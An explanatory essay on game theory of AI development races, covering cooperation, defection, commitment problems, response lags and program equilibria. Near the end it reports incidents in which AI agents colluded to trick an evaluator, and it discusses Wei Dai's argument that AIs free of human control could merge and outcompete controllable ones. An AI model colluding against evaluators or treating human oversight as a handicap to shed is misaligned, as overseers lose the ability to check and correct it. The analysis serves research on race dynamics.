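# Does defection beat cooperation in AI development races, and can institutions form in time?

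## What do cooperation and defection mean in an AI development race?

An AI development race is a contest among several parties to build more capable artificial intelligence first. Most of the parties are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or states, above all the United States and China. Each must repeatedly decide how much time and money to spend on making its systems safe when a rival may be spending less. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, *cooperation* means keeping to a restraint that requires each player to give something up but leaves all of them better off if all keep to it. *Defection* means dropping that restraint to gain on those who keep it. Neither word implies praise or blame. Two firms that jointly keep their prices high are cooperating in this sense, even though their customers pay more.

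### Players, prizes and restraint

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI able to take over the thinking that people now do in nearly all work of economic or military importance. The first country to build AGI might set technical standards, enter new markets before anyone else and gain a military edge.

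For companies, the prizes are more ordinary. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and an early claim on hardware, data and research talent while these are scarce. A *resource grab* means taking such things in a way that immediately strengthens the taker. Being first is not always an advantage, though, because a latecomer can build on the front-runner's research and knows more about the market and the coming regulation. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge this and say they are analyzing the more pessimistic cases, where being first is at least moderately valuable.

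In some arguments, AI systems are players too. A firm may hand decisions to software agents that bargain with other firms' agents. An AI system with its own aims would face a choice much like a company's, between keeping to limits that others also keep and taking what it can.

For Askell and colleagues, restraint means testing a system's safety and security during development, studying its likely social effects before release, delaying the release until the evidence is good enough, and abandoning projects that fail. This takes staff and months of work. It can also make the product worse, as a speed limit might for a self-driving car, or rule out a sale, such as that of a facial recognition system that would undermine civil liberties.

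Restraint also comes in degrees. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let a firm choose any development speed from zero (*pausing*) to one (*racing*). A firm that is *pacing* chooses a speed in between, so that its capabilities grow only as fast as safety advances. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create this option. The simplest games give each player only two moves, hold back or press ahead.

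### Payoffs and equilibrium

A *payoff* is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, including money, power, conscience and fear of disaster. A rational player, selfish or not, picks the move that brings it the higher payoff. Askell and colleagues often treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they say they do not find this plausible and that treating companies this way can make it come true.

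A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Such a set is stable, but it may leave every player worse off than a different set of choices would.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asks why states sometimes cooperate with no government above them, and compares three games, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. The payoff tables for all three can use the same four numbers, 5, 3, 1 and 0, arranged differently. In a game played once, the order of the payoffs matters much more than their size. In each cell below, company A's payoff comes first.

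### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies have each promised to test every new model for six months before release. Keeping the promise slows both companies down, and no court will enforce it.

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A presses ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the promise whatever B does, which means that defection *dominates*. The same is true for B, so both break the promise and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and a company that went back to testing while the other didn't would drop from 1 to 0.

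According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for defection requires each player to know only its own payoffs. A player that is quite certain the other will keep its word still does better by cheating, so trust alone does not solve the problem.

Writers on AI use this game more often than the others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of game scenarios about AI risk, uses it to represent capability races. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over autonomous weapons. Both sides would do well if both kept to a limit, but the minister would do best by accelerating while the rival kept to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), find the same structure in the case for racing. They dispute that case because they think racing is so risky, and provokes so much racing by others, that it is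 not in a country's own interest. If they are right, the payoffs in the table are wrong and defection no longer dominates.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt gets its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, and any one of them can leave to chase a hare. An AI version might be a safety standard that wins the public's trust only if both companies follow it.

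| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A presses ahead** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by doing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back and 3 by pressing ahead. If B presses ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pressing ahead. Mutual restraint and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. A's expected payoff is 5*q* from holding back and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from pressing ahead, so holding back is better for A when *q* is greater than one third.

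That threshold does depend on the size of the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who waits alone for the stag gets nothing. A hunter should therefore wait for the stag only if more than three-quarters sure that the partner will too, so two people who both prefer the stag can easily end up with hares.

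Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to states that would all prefer to disarm. One state may fear that another has misread the situation, cannot control itself, or distrusts some third party. Voicing this suspicion makes it worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect a defection. Sometimes states don't consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which weighed what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

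### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses face. Two AI developers engage in similar brinkmanship when they push towards a level of capability that neither can control, even though a shared disaster would be worse for each than losing the race.

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A presses ahead** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

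A does best by pressing ahead if B holds back, and by holding back if B presses ahead, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. There are therefore two Nash equilibria in which one company holds back and the other presses ahead, and each company prefers the one where its rival holds back. With *q* again as the chance that B holds back, pressing ahead is worth 5*q* to A and holding back is worth 1 + 2*q*. These are the same formulas as in the stag hunt with the two actions swapped, so a believable promise of restraint, which makes a rival more willing to hold back in a stag hunt, encourages it to press ahead in chicken.

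"Defection" can therefore have different motives. In the stag hunt, a player defects because it fears being the only one to cooperate. In chicken, it defects for gain, while fear gives it a reason to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma contains both motives for defecting, so Jervis describes both offensive and defensive incentives to defect in that game. The right remedy depends on the motive, because reassurance can reduce fear but won't stop a player who would cheat a partner it trusts.

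An AI race may also not be a dilemma at all. Oye advises anyone who sees a conflict to think first of *Deadlock*, a game in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint, so the sides have no common interest in restraint. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6. Each round on its own is therefore Deadlock, but the whole race becomes a social dilemma once the accumulated risk of disaster from unsafe play exceeds about 13 percent. Two people who agree about every commercial fact can thus disagree about which game the developers are in because they disagree about the danger.

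### Four separate questions

People who ask whether defection "wins" may be asking any of four things.

One question is whether a player does better by defecting than it would have done by cooperating. This is different from whether it finishes ahead of its rival. In the stag hunt, a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0, but the defector would have got 5 by cooperating.

Another question is whether defectors survive and spread. In a simple model, many companies meet in pairs, and the more successful kind grows because investors fund it and others copy it. Let *x* be the share of cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator averages 3*x* and a defector 1 + 4*x*, which is always more, so defectors take over and the average payoff falls from 3 to 1. In chicken, defectors spread only until they make up two-thirds of the population, because beyond that point they meet each other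 too often. In the stag hunt, cooperation takes over if more than a third of the companies begin as cooperators, and otherwise dies out. These results assume many companies and many meetings, and a race among a handful of developers may have neither.

Third, whether the *group is worse off* depends on who belongs to it. The tables list only two companies. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as buyers. Defectors also differ in how much harm they do. The philosopher Philip Pettit, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the free rider, who enjoys a common benefit without contributing to it, from the "foul dealer", who leaves the others worse off than if everyone had defected. In his example, everyone disarms except one holdout, who can then subjugate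 the rest.

An *institution*, a standing set of rules with some means of checking and enforcing them, could change whether defection beats cooperation if it forms before the race ends. Suppose that the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above are amounts, and that a regulator fines each company 3 for breaking the testing promise. Cheating a faithful rival now brings 2 instead of 5, and mutual cheating brings −2 instead of 1. Each company does better by keeping the promise whatever its rival does, so the dilemma is gone. But if the regulator catches only half the breaches, the expected fine is 1.5. Cheating a faithful rival then brings 3.5, more than the 3 from honesty, while mutual cheating brings −0.5, less than the 0 that a lone cooperator gets. This partial enforcement turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. *Verification*, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement,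 therefore matters as much here as the penalty.

A fine is only one way to encourage cooperation. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour it, and four of them correspond to the cells of the table: large shared gains from mutual restraint, small losses for a lone cooperator, small gains for a lone defector and large shared losses from mutual defection. The fifth is trust, which affects *q*. Companies within a single country are already subject to courts and regulators that can influence all five conditions. Jervis starts from the fact that states have no authority above them that can make and enforce laws.

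### Why time matters

Rules and threats influence a player only if it expects another round. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that ends the game. On that assumption, a company that breaks the testing promise in the last round before AGI has no later round in which to face consequences.

How much is lost at that point depends on the prize. A contest is *winner-take-all* if the first to finish gets nearly all the value and the others almost none. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A company might capture a whole market without gaining a decisive strategic advantage, since it would still have to obey the police. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that has gained such an advantage and must choose whether to exploit it. The state might choose not to, but that would be its own decision. A rule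 that arrives after the lead has become permanent restrains no one, because the others no longer have the means to defect and no one can make the leader comply.

The *response lag* is the time from a defection to the moment when others have noticed it and acted on it. Fudenberg and Koh observe that a long lag lets the defector build a larger lead before any rival responds. A player that can survive being cheated for a while can wait to see what the other does, so it need not defect as a precaution. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. The sea protected Britain, so it could let an aggressor show its intentions and stop it afterwards. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear.

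Askell and colleagues consider the case for a definite endpoint speculative, and point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and no single step decides the outcome. In that kind of race, a rule adopted late would still apply to competing companies, unless one had already become too strong to catch.

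## Why could a defector beat a cooperator who is just as intelligent?

Suppose two AI companies are equally good at research, own the same number of chips, and have promised each other to use half of those chips for safety work. Company A then moves all of its chips to building a stronger model. Company B could have done the same, but it keeps its promise. A pulls ahead because it is using more chips to build its model, and B's equal skill at research is not enough to make up the difference.

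The argument that A can win this way has four premises. A and B have equal ability, so B can't count on outwitting A later. A can grab a resource now, such as computing power. What A takes helps it take more, for example because a better model helps to write the next one. The response lag is long, so B punishes A late. Equal ability is stipulated, but the other three premises are assumptions about the world, and the argument loses most of its force if any of them is false.

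A may defect only to stay in business and improve its models, without being greedy or foolish. It may even foresee that its lead will eventually cause trouble. Defecting can still benefit A if the trouble falls on others or arrives after A has won.

### Why can't intelligent players simply make a deal?

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting is destructive and risky. Under very broad conditions, there is therefore some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational states that fight anyway have either failed to find such a settlement or could not rely on it being kept.

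Two states may fail to find a deal because each hides its strength or resolve to bargain better. They may also face a *commitment problem*, in which both would prefer a deal that at least one would have reason to break and nobody can enforce. In Fearon's commitment problems, the states have no secrets and their motives never change. Each already understands the other perfectly, so greater insight would not help them.

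His simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Repeating a game often makes cooperation possible because players can retaliate in later rounds, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't retaliate.

The same thing can happen between states when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose two equal states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 70 percent chance of winning it all if it strikes first, 30 percent if it strikes second and 50 percent if both strike together, and war does 10 worth of damage to each. A state that strikes first expects 70 − 10 = 60, so it will keep only a peace that gives it at least 60. The other state also needs 60, and there is only 100 to share. Yet both would prefer an even split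 to a war in which both strike together, which is worth 40 to each. In general, no peaceful split will hold without outside enforcement when the gain from striking first instead of second (here 40) is greater than the total damage to both sides (here 20).

Fearon doubted that this extreme case is common. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had been at peace with the same military technology until then. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages shrink the set of workable bargains, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

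A commitment problem can also arise without a surprise attack, when one side is becoming stronger. The rising side may promise to be moderate later, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the other side will have to give way. The declining side may therefore prefer to fight while it still can. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power, and a Russian promise not to press too hard in the Balkans would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not claim that this fear alone caused the war.

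*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general threshold for how large such a shift must be. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the *bargaining surplus*, which is what remains to be shared after each side receives what it could secure by force. In the paper's model of a rising state, patient players fight if that state's chance of winning rises by more than *f*/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 10 percent, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20 percent, the rise must exceed 25 points. Large, rapid shifts may not leave time to adjust the bargain, as slow ones do.

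Some prizes give power to whoever holds them. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Similarly, a company that gives up chips to a rival becomes less able to refuse the rival's next demand. In Powell's analysis, the two sides never fight if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. Instead, the stronger side keeps demanding as much as the weaker side will accept. A cooperator can therefore give up a great deal without open conflict, which is how one would expect a contest between companies to look.

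One possible way out is for the sides to bargain over the source of the shift itself. A rising state can have an incentive to limit its new strength or hand some of it over if this saves it from attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains. A leading AI developer could do something similar by sharing a model or accepting a limit on its chips. But this would depend on verification, because others would need to see and count the chips.

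Writers on AI disagree about how far the analogy with war goes. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. Companies have a sheriff, the state, so the gunslingers better represent rival states, or companies whose states will not act against them.

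### How late can punishment come?

Most breaches of an agreement do not eliminate the other party, so the threat of punishment can deter them. The usual threat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is *grim trigger*: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. *Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (2025) states the textbook result that, with these payoffs, grim trigger sustains cooperation if each player gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one.

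A "round" in that condition has no fixed length. The length that matters in a race is the response lag, so it helps to rewrite the condition in calendar time. Let *L* be this lag in years, and let the payoffs be yearly amounts, with *T* = 5 for a lone defector, *R* = 3 for mutual cooperation and *P* = 1 for mutual defection.

Players also give less weight to later payoffs. The *effective discount rate*, *d*, measures how quickly that weight falls. It combines ordinary impatience with the *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that the game ends if it has not ended yet. A payoff that begins after the lag *L* has the weight *w* = *e*^(−*dL*) today.

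Cooperating forever is worth *R*/*d*. Defecting brings *T* a year during the lag and *P* a year afterwards, which is worth [*T*(1 − *w*) + *Pw*]/*d*. Cooperation therefore holds if

*R* ≥ *T*(1 − *w*) + *Pw*, or *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

This is the textbook condition again, with the lag as the length of a round. Solving it for *L* gives

*L* ≤ ln((*T* − *P*)/(*T* − *R*)) / *d*.

With these payoffs the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69.

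| Effective discount rate (*d*) | Average time left, if players are otherwise patient | Longest lag that cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 10 years | 6.9 years |
| 1 a year | 1 year | 8.3 months |
| 3 a year | 4 months | 2.8 months |

The temptation to cheat is the same in every row, and only the players' view of the future differs. Inspectors who need a year to uncover a breach and organise a response would be quick enough in the first row but too slow in the others. So a widespread belief that the race will end soon can destroy cooperation, even if the belief is wrong and nobody has become greedier.

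The exact figures depend on the payoffs. At *d* = 1, raising the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 7 cuts the longest tolerable lag from 8.3 months to 4.9, while lowering it to 4 extends the lag to 13 months. The formula also assumes that the rival always detects a breach and then punishes it forever. An uncertain or temporary penalty has to arrive sooner to deter a breach.

Delay also hurts cooperation in other models. In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025), two players act through agents at many locations, and an alarm about cheating takes time to travel between them. The longer it takes, the more locations a cheat can exploit before the other side's agents hear of it, and if it takes too long, the game may end first. In the simulations of *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022), players can contribute to a common fund or benefit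 from it without contributing, and some pay to have the free riders fined. Collecting the fines five steps late left more defectors than collecting them at once.

However, delay does not always prevent cooperation. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) cites a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that players who observe each other late can still cooperate if they wait long enough before reacting. It also cites work on a prisoner's dilemma with players free to switch at any moment, in which quicker reactions led to more cooperation. These results are compatible because the proof shows only that cooperation is possible despite the delay. In the formula above, any given lag is likewise tolerable if *d* is low enough, but *d* is high in a race that players expect to end soon.

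### When the defector can win outright

So far the cooperator has always survived to retaliate. Now suppose that during the lag the defector has a probability *q* of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody can punish it, and that this prize is worth *W*. To keep the algebra short, ignore what the players earn during the lag itself. Cooperating is worth *R*/*d*, and defecting is worth *qW* + (1 − *q*)*P*/*d*. Cooperation then requires

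*q* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*dW* − *P*).

The product *dW* expresses the prize as a yearly income, which can be compared with the 3 a year from mutual cooperation. If the prize is worth 9 a year, the limit on *q* is 2/8, or 25 percent. The limit falls to 10 percent for a prize worth 21 a year and to 2 percent for one worth 101. If the prize is worth no more than 3 a year, a player would keep cooperating even if victory were certain. People who disagree about whether cooperation can last may therefore be disagreeing about *W*, that is, about how much better it is to dominate the field than to share it.

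If the hazard rate of an outright win is 1 a year, a lone defector reaches a 25 percent chance of winning after about 3.5 months. Including earnings during the lag makes the condition for cooperation stricter. At *d* = 1, cooperation survives a lag of only about 2.4 months, compared with 8.3 months when nobody can win outright.

Patience gives less protection here than it did against ordinary cheating. With a prize worth 9 a year, the limit on *q* stays at 25 percent whatever the discount rate, because a player who cares more about the future values both the prize and the lost cooperation more. In some models patience is harmful. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied two identical rivals who dispute a prize that returns every period. They can divide it peacefully, but each must keep paying for arms to protect its share, since neither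 can make a binding promise to disarm. If they fight, the loser drops out for good and the winner gets the whole prize from then on.

Suppose a prize is worth 100 a year, each side spends 10 a year on arms, and a fight would destroy 40 of this year's prize. If the two sides split the prize peacefully, each gets 50 − 10 = 40 a year. If they fight, each gets an average of 20 less this year, but then has an even chance of receiving 100 a year with no need for arms. That averages 50 a year, which is 10 more than peace gives. A player who cares only about this year will settle, but one who gives all the later years together more than twice as much weight as this year will fight.

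McBride and Skaperdas tested the idea in a laboratory, where subjects chose between a certain payoff from settling and the uncertain result of a conflict. Raising the probability that the game would continue led to more conflict, especially compared with a game played only once. Tingley studied a different setting, in which one side expects to lose bargaining strength, and also found that a greater likelihood of continued interaction makes war more likely. In ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, it leads to more cooperation instead, because everyone survives to punish a cheat.

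If punishment would come too late, one remedy is to require a deposit beforehand, which players lose if they defect. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) analyses this remedy in games with a known last round. The deposit must at least equal the one-time gain from cheating in the last round, no matter how patient the players are or how long the game lasts. With the payoffs used above and one-year rounds, that gain is 5 − 3 = 2, which a company could probably afford. But if the last round offers a chance of permanent dominance, the deposit must be worth at least as much as that chance, and a player who has won outright might take its deposit back despite having defected.

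### Gains that compound

A temporary advantage matters more if it produces further advantages. Suppose A and B begin with equal resources, but A defects and then doubles its resources every four months while B doubles its own every six. After one year A has grown eightfold and B fourfold, so A leads by 2 to 1. After two years A has grown 64-fold and B 16-fold, so the lead is 4 to 1. B falls further behind even though it has never stopped growing and has far more resources than it started with.

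Suppose B notices after a year, drops its restraint and matches A's rate of growth. A's lead then stays at 2 to 1 for as long as both keep growing at that rate. To catch up, B would have to grow faster than A for a while, or take something away from A. This is why a punishment severe enough to deter A if it came at once can fail if it comes late.

A head start widens in proportion only if having more resources makes a player grow faster. If A seizes 10 percent more chips than B and both then double their stock every six months, A is still exactly 10 percent ahead years later. If additional resources bring diminishing returns, B grows faster and the gap closes. We would have to measure how large real AI developers' leads are and how long they last.

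In an open fight, compounding also leads each side to put more effort into taking or guarding resources, because a resource is worth more if it can be reinvested. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modelled a conflict over time and found that it wastes more when resources can grow faster or when the players value the future more.

### Could the cooperators gang up?

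The argument so far involves only one defector and one cooperator. With more players, the cooperators can pool their resources, and a defector would have to be much stronger to beat them all together than to beat any one of them. Small and medium-sized powers have often survived next to a larger one by forming alliances. Any player might be the next victim, so all of them have a reason to help each other. And since no one knows who will pull ahead, they all have a reason to agree in advance on limits for whoever does.

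The compounding example gives a rough idea of how long such a coalition has to act. A's resources relative to each rival double every year, so A matches two rivals combined after one year and four after two years. Four cooperators therefore have more resources than A, the lone defector, for the first two years. They have nearly three times as much as A after six months, but only half as much after three years. Doubling the number of cooperators adds only one year.

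This makes the coalition objection strong where there are several comparable players and a lead grows slowly. It is weaker in a race between two states, where there may be nobody else of similar strength to join. Punishing A also takes money and effort, and each coalition member would rather leave that to the others. A can exploit this by offering one member a share of the gains. Resources also do not always add up as easily as in the arithmetic, because four companies with separate data centres, secrets and software do not automatically become one company four times as large.

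A may also compete in areas the coalition isn't monitoring. If the members agree to cap everyone's chips, A can seek an advantage in data, better algorithms, or influence over the people who write the rules. The coalition then needs some check on each of these.

A more philosophical version of the dispute is about whether coalitions that spend resources on safety, human welfare and other values will lose to rivals that spend everything on growth. Pessimists expect competition to eliminate whatever doesn't help a player win. Optimists answer that honesty, fairness and anger at cheats evolved under fierce competition because they let groups work together. If so, some values would return at least as much as a coalition spends on them. This is a good reply for values that hold a coalition together, but it is less reassuring about care for people with no bargaining power, whom a coalition could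 abandon without becoming weaker.

### Would a grab give itself away?

A sudden purchase of chips or a wave of hiring is hard to hide and may alert every rival. If rivals can respond within weeks, *L* is small, and defection may not leave the defector better off under any of the conditions above. In that case, the argument holds only for breaches that outsiders find hard to see. Possible examples are moving existing chips from safety work to training, as A did at the beginning, and shortening a test in secret.

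After rivals notice a breach, they must still agree that it occurred and was serious, then choose a penalty and apply it. Some models of AI races treat the delay in detection separately for this reason. Rivals who discover a breach also don't always return to the agreement. They may instead grab whatever is left, which punishes A but also ends everyone's restraint.

A player planning to defect has good reason to conceal how much it could gain. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon notes that Japan might have won concessions by showing the Russians their error, but they had no reason to believe Japanese announcements, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it. An AI developer that has found a way to train models much faster would be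 in a similar position. Proving this to rivals might win it a better bargain but would also help them catch up.

### What if conflict or dominance destroys the prize?

A war over AI could wreck the data centres that both sides want, and a reckless race could end in a disaster for everyone. Under Powell's condition, if fighting destroys half the prize, *f*/(1 − *f*) equals 1, and even a jump from no chance of winning to certain victory is not enough to make patient players fight. *The Costs of Conflict* adds that destruction plausibly increases with the amount of arms, rather than being fixed as in many models, and that this makes cooperation more likely.

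This objection is strong where seizing something destroys it, but much of what AI developers compete for survives being taken. A researcher who changes employers can still do research, and chips work just as well for the company that outbids its rival. A shared disaster could destroy everything, but that danger deters a player only to the extent that the player believes in it.

Dominance may also harm the dominant company, because driving out its rivals removes the variety of ideas it was learning from. But this loss comes late, so its weight in today's decision depends on the company's effective discount rate. A loss of 100 due in three years counts as 74 at a rate of 0.1 a year, but only about 5 at a rate of 1 a year. A company convinced that the race is almost over has a high effective rate and will barely count the loss. It might become more careful after winning, when it no longer expects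 the game to end, but that will not bring its rivals back. A dominant company can also often shift the damage onto others, and then it has no reason to stop even if it foresees the damage perfectly.

### What if cooperators grow faster?

Cooperators can share research, avoid duplicating safety tests, and trade with partners who trust them. Intense competition among plankton has not produced a single species that drives out all the others. Returns diminish, an organism that spends energy on one ability has less for another, and a very successful species becomes a target for others that specialise in exploiting it. Large empires have similarly stopped growing because a pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would try to take the throne.

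Some of these brakes may be weaker in a race between AI developers. Ecosystems have many species and generations, whereas a race may have only a handful of players and end after a few rounds. A developer that can run thousands of copies of one AI system may also have less trouble with disloyalty than a ruler who relies on generals, provided the copies do what it wants. Defectors can also often share in the benefits of cooperation. If the cooperators publish their research, the defector can read it too, at least until they discover the breach and stop publishing.

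Still, growth can reverse the earlier arithmetic. Suppose A's grab immediately doubles its resources, giving it twice as much as each cooperator, but the others then shut it out of their shared research. A's resources now double only every six months, while each cooperator's double every four. The cooperators catch up after one year and each have twice as much as A after two, so A has to win within the first year.

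## Do smarter players cooperate more?

Fearon's two gunslingers understand each other perfectly but still can't cooperate, because neither can commit to keeping a promise. A person can't show a stranger what they will decide tomorrow. But an AI system is software that its owner can copy, inspect and rewrite, so it might be able to make believable promises that people and companies can't. If so, the argument for defection would weaken as AI systems became more capable, at least where the systems themselves make the decisions.

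### How could AI systems coordinate cheaply?

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. His main example is merging. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number that expresses how much an agent wants it. Two AIs could combine their utility functions, for instance by adding them, and hand everything they control to one new agent that pursues the combined function. In the earlier example, two equal states dispute something worth 100, and a war in which both strike together is worth only 40 to each. A merged agent that cared equally about both sides' aims could give each side 50. Neither side would still exist separately, so neither could break the deal and they would not need anyone to enforce it.

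The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely alongside much more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people's property. Dai concludes that machines that can merge have no need of such laws. Dai also points out that an AI that people can shut down or modify could probably not merge with one that they can't. If merging is an advantage in competition, human control would be a handicap. An agreement between AIs might therefore end the race between them and still leave people worse off.

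AIs could also bind themselves without merging. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) builds on this definition. The "program" may be software, a company's bylaws or a country's constitution, as long as the other side can read it.

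In the prisoner's dilemma from before, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose A and B both submit a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The programs are identical, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets 1 at most. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and can't punish each other afterwards. The response lag is effectively zero because B's response to a defection is already in B's program.

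CliqueBot is brittle because one extra space in the code makes two programs different. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", instead searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so nobody can exploit it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. If a proof that both cooperate existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so it would be true that both cooperate. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove this conditional can also prove that both cooperate, and the programs then find that proof.

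Another kind of program runs a copy of its opponent and does whatever the copy does. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) considers programs that, with some small probability, cooperate without running the simulation. If that probability is 5 percent, a player that always defects gets 5 in one game out of twenty and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

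Players who think alike might cooperate without reading each other's code. Let *s* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, and suppose that A treats its own choice as evidence of B's. A then expects a payoff of 3*s* from cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) from defecting, so cooperation is better if *s* is more than 5/7, or about 71 percent. Many game theorists reject this reasoning because A's choice does not cause B's. The reasoning also requires A and B to decide in similar ways, and two equally intelligent players may decide very differently.

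Some AI agents have already cooperated in ways that simple self-interest does not explain. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. But these agents belonged to the same developer, so we can't tell whether agents from rival developers would do the same.

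### Why might cheap coordination fail?

A short program is much easier to read than a modern AI system, which is largely billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Inspecting those numbers is more like looking at a brain scan than reading a company's bylaws. The system may also have no explicit utility function to merge with another's. Those who think coordination would be easy answer that two AIs could jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. But each AI would have to check that the successor has those values, which again requires reading a complicated system.

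Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might be used to read other players' programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted Python programs that could read each other before playing, and populations of models settled into approximate program equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) acknowledges serious practical obstacles to program equilibrium, and uses language models to estimate what a program will do instead of proving it.

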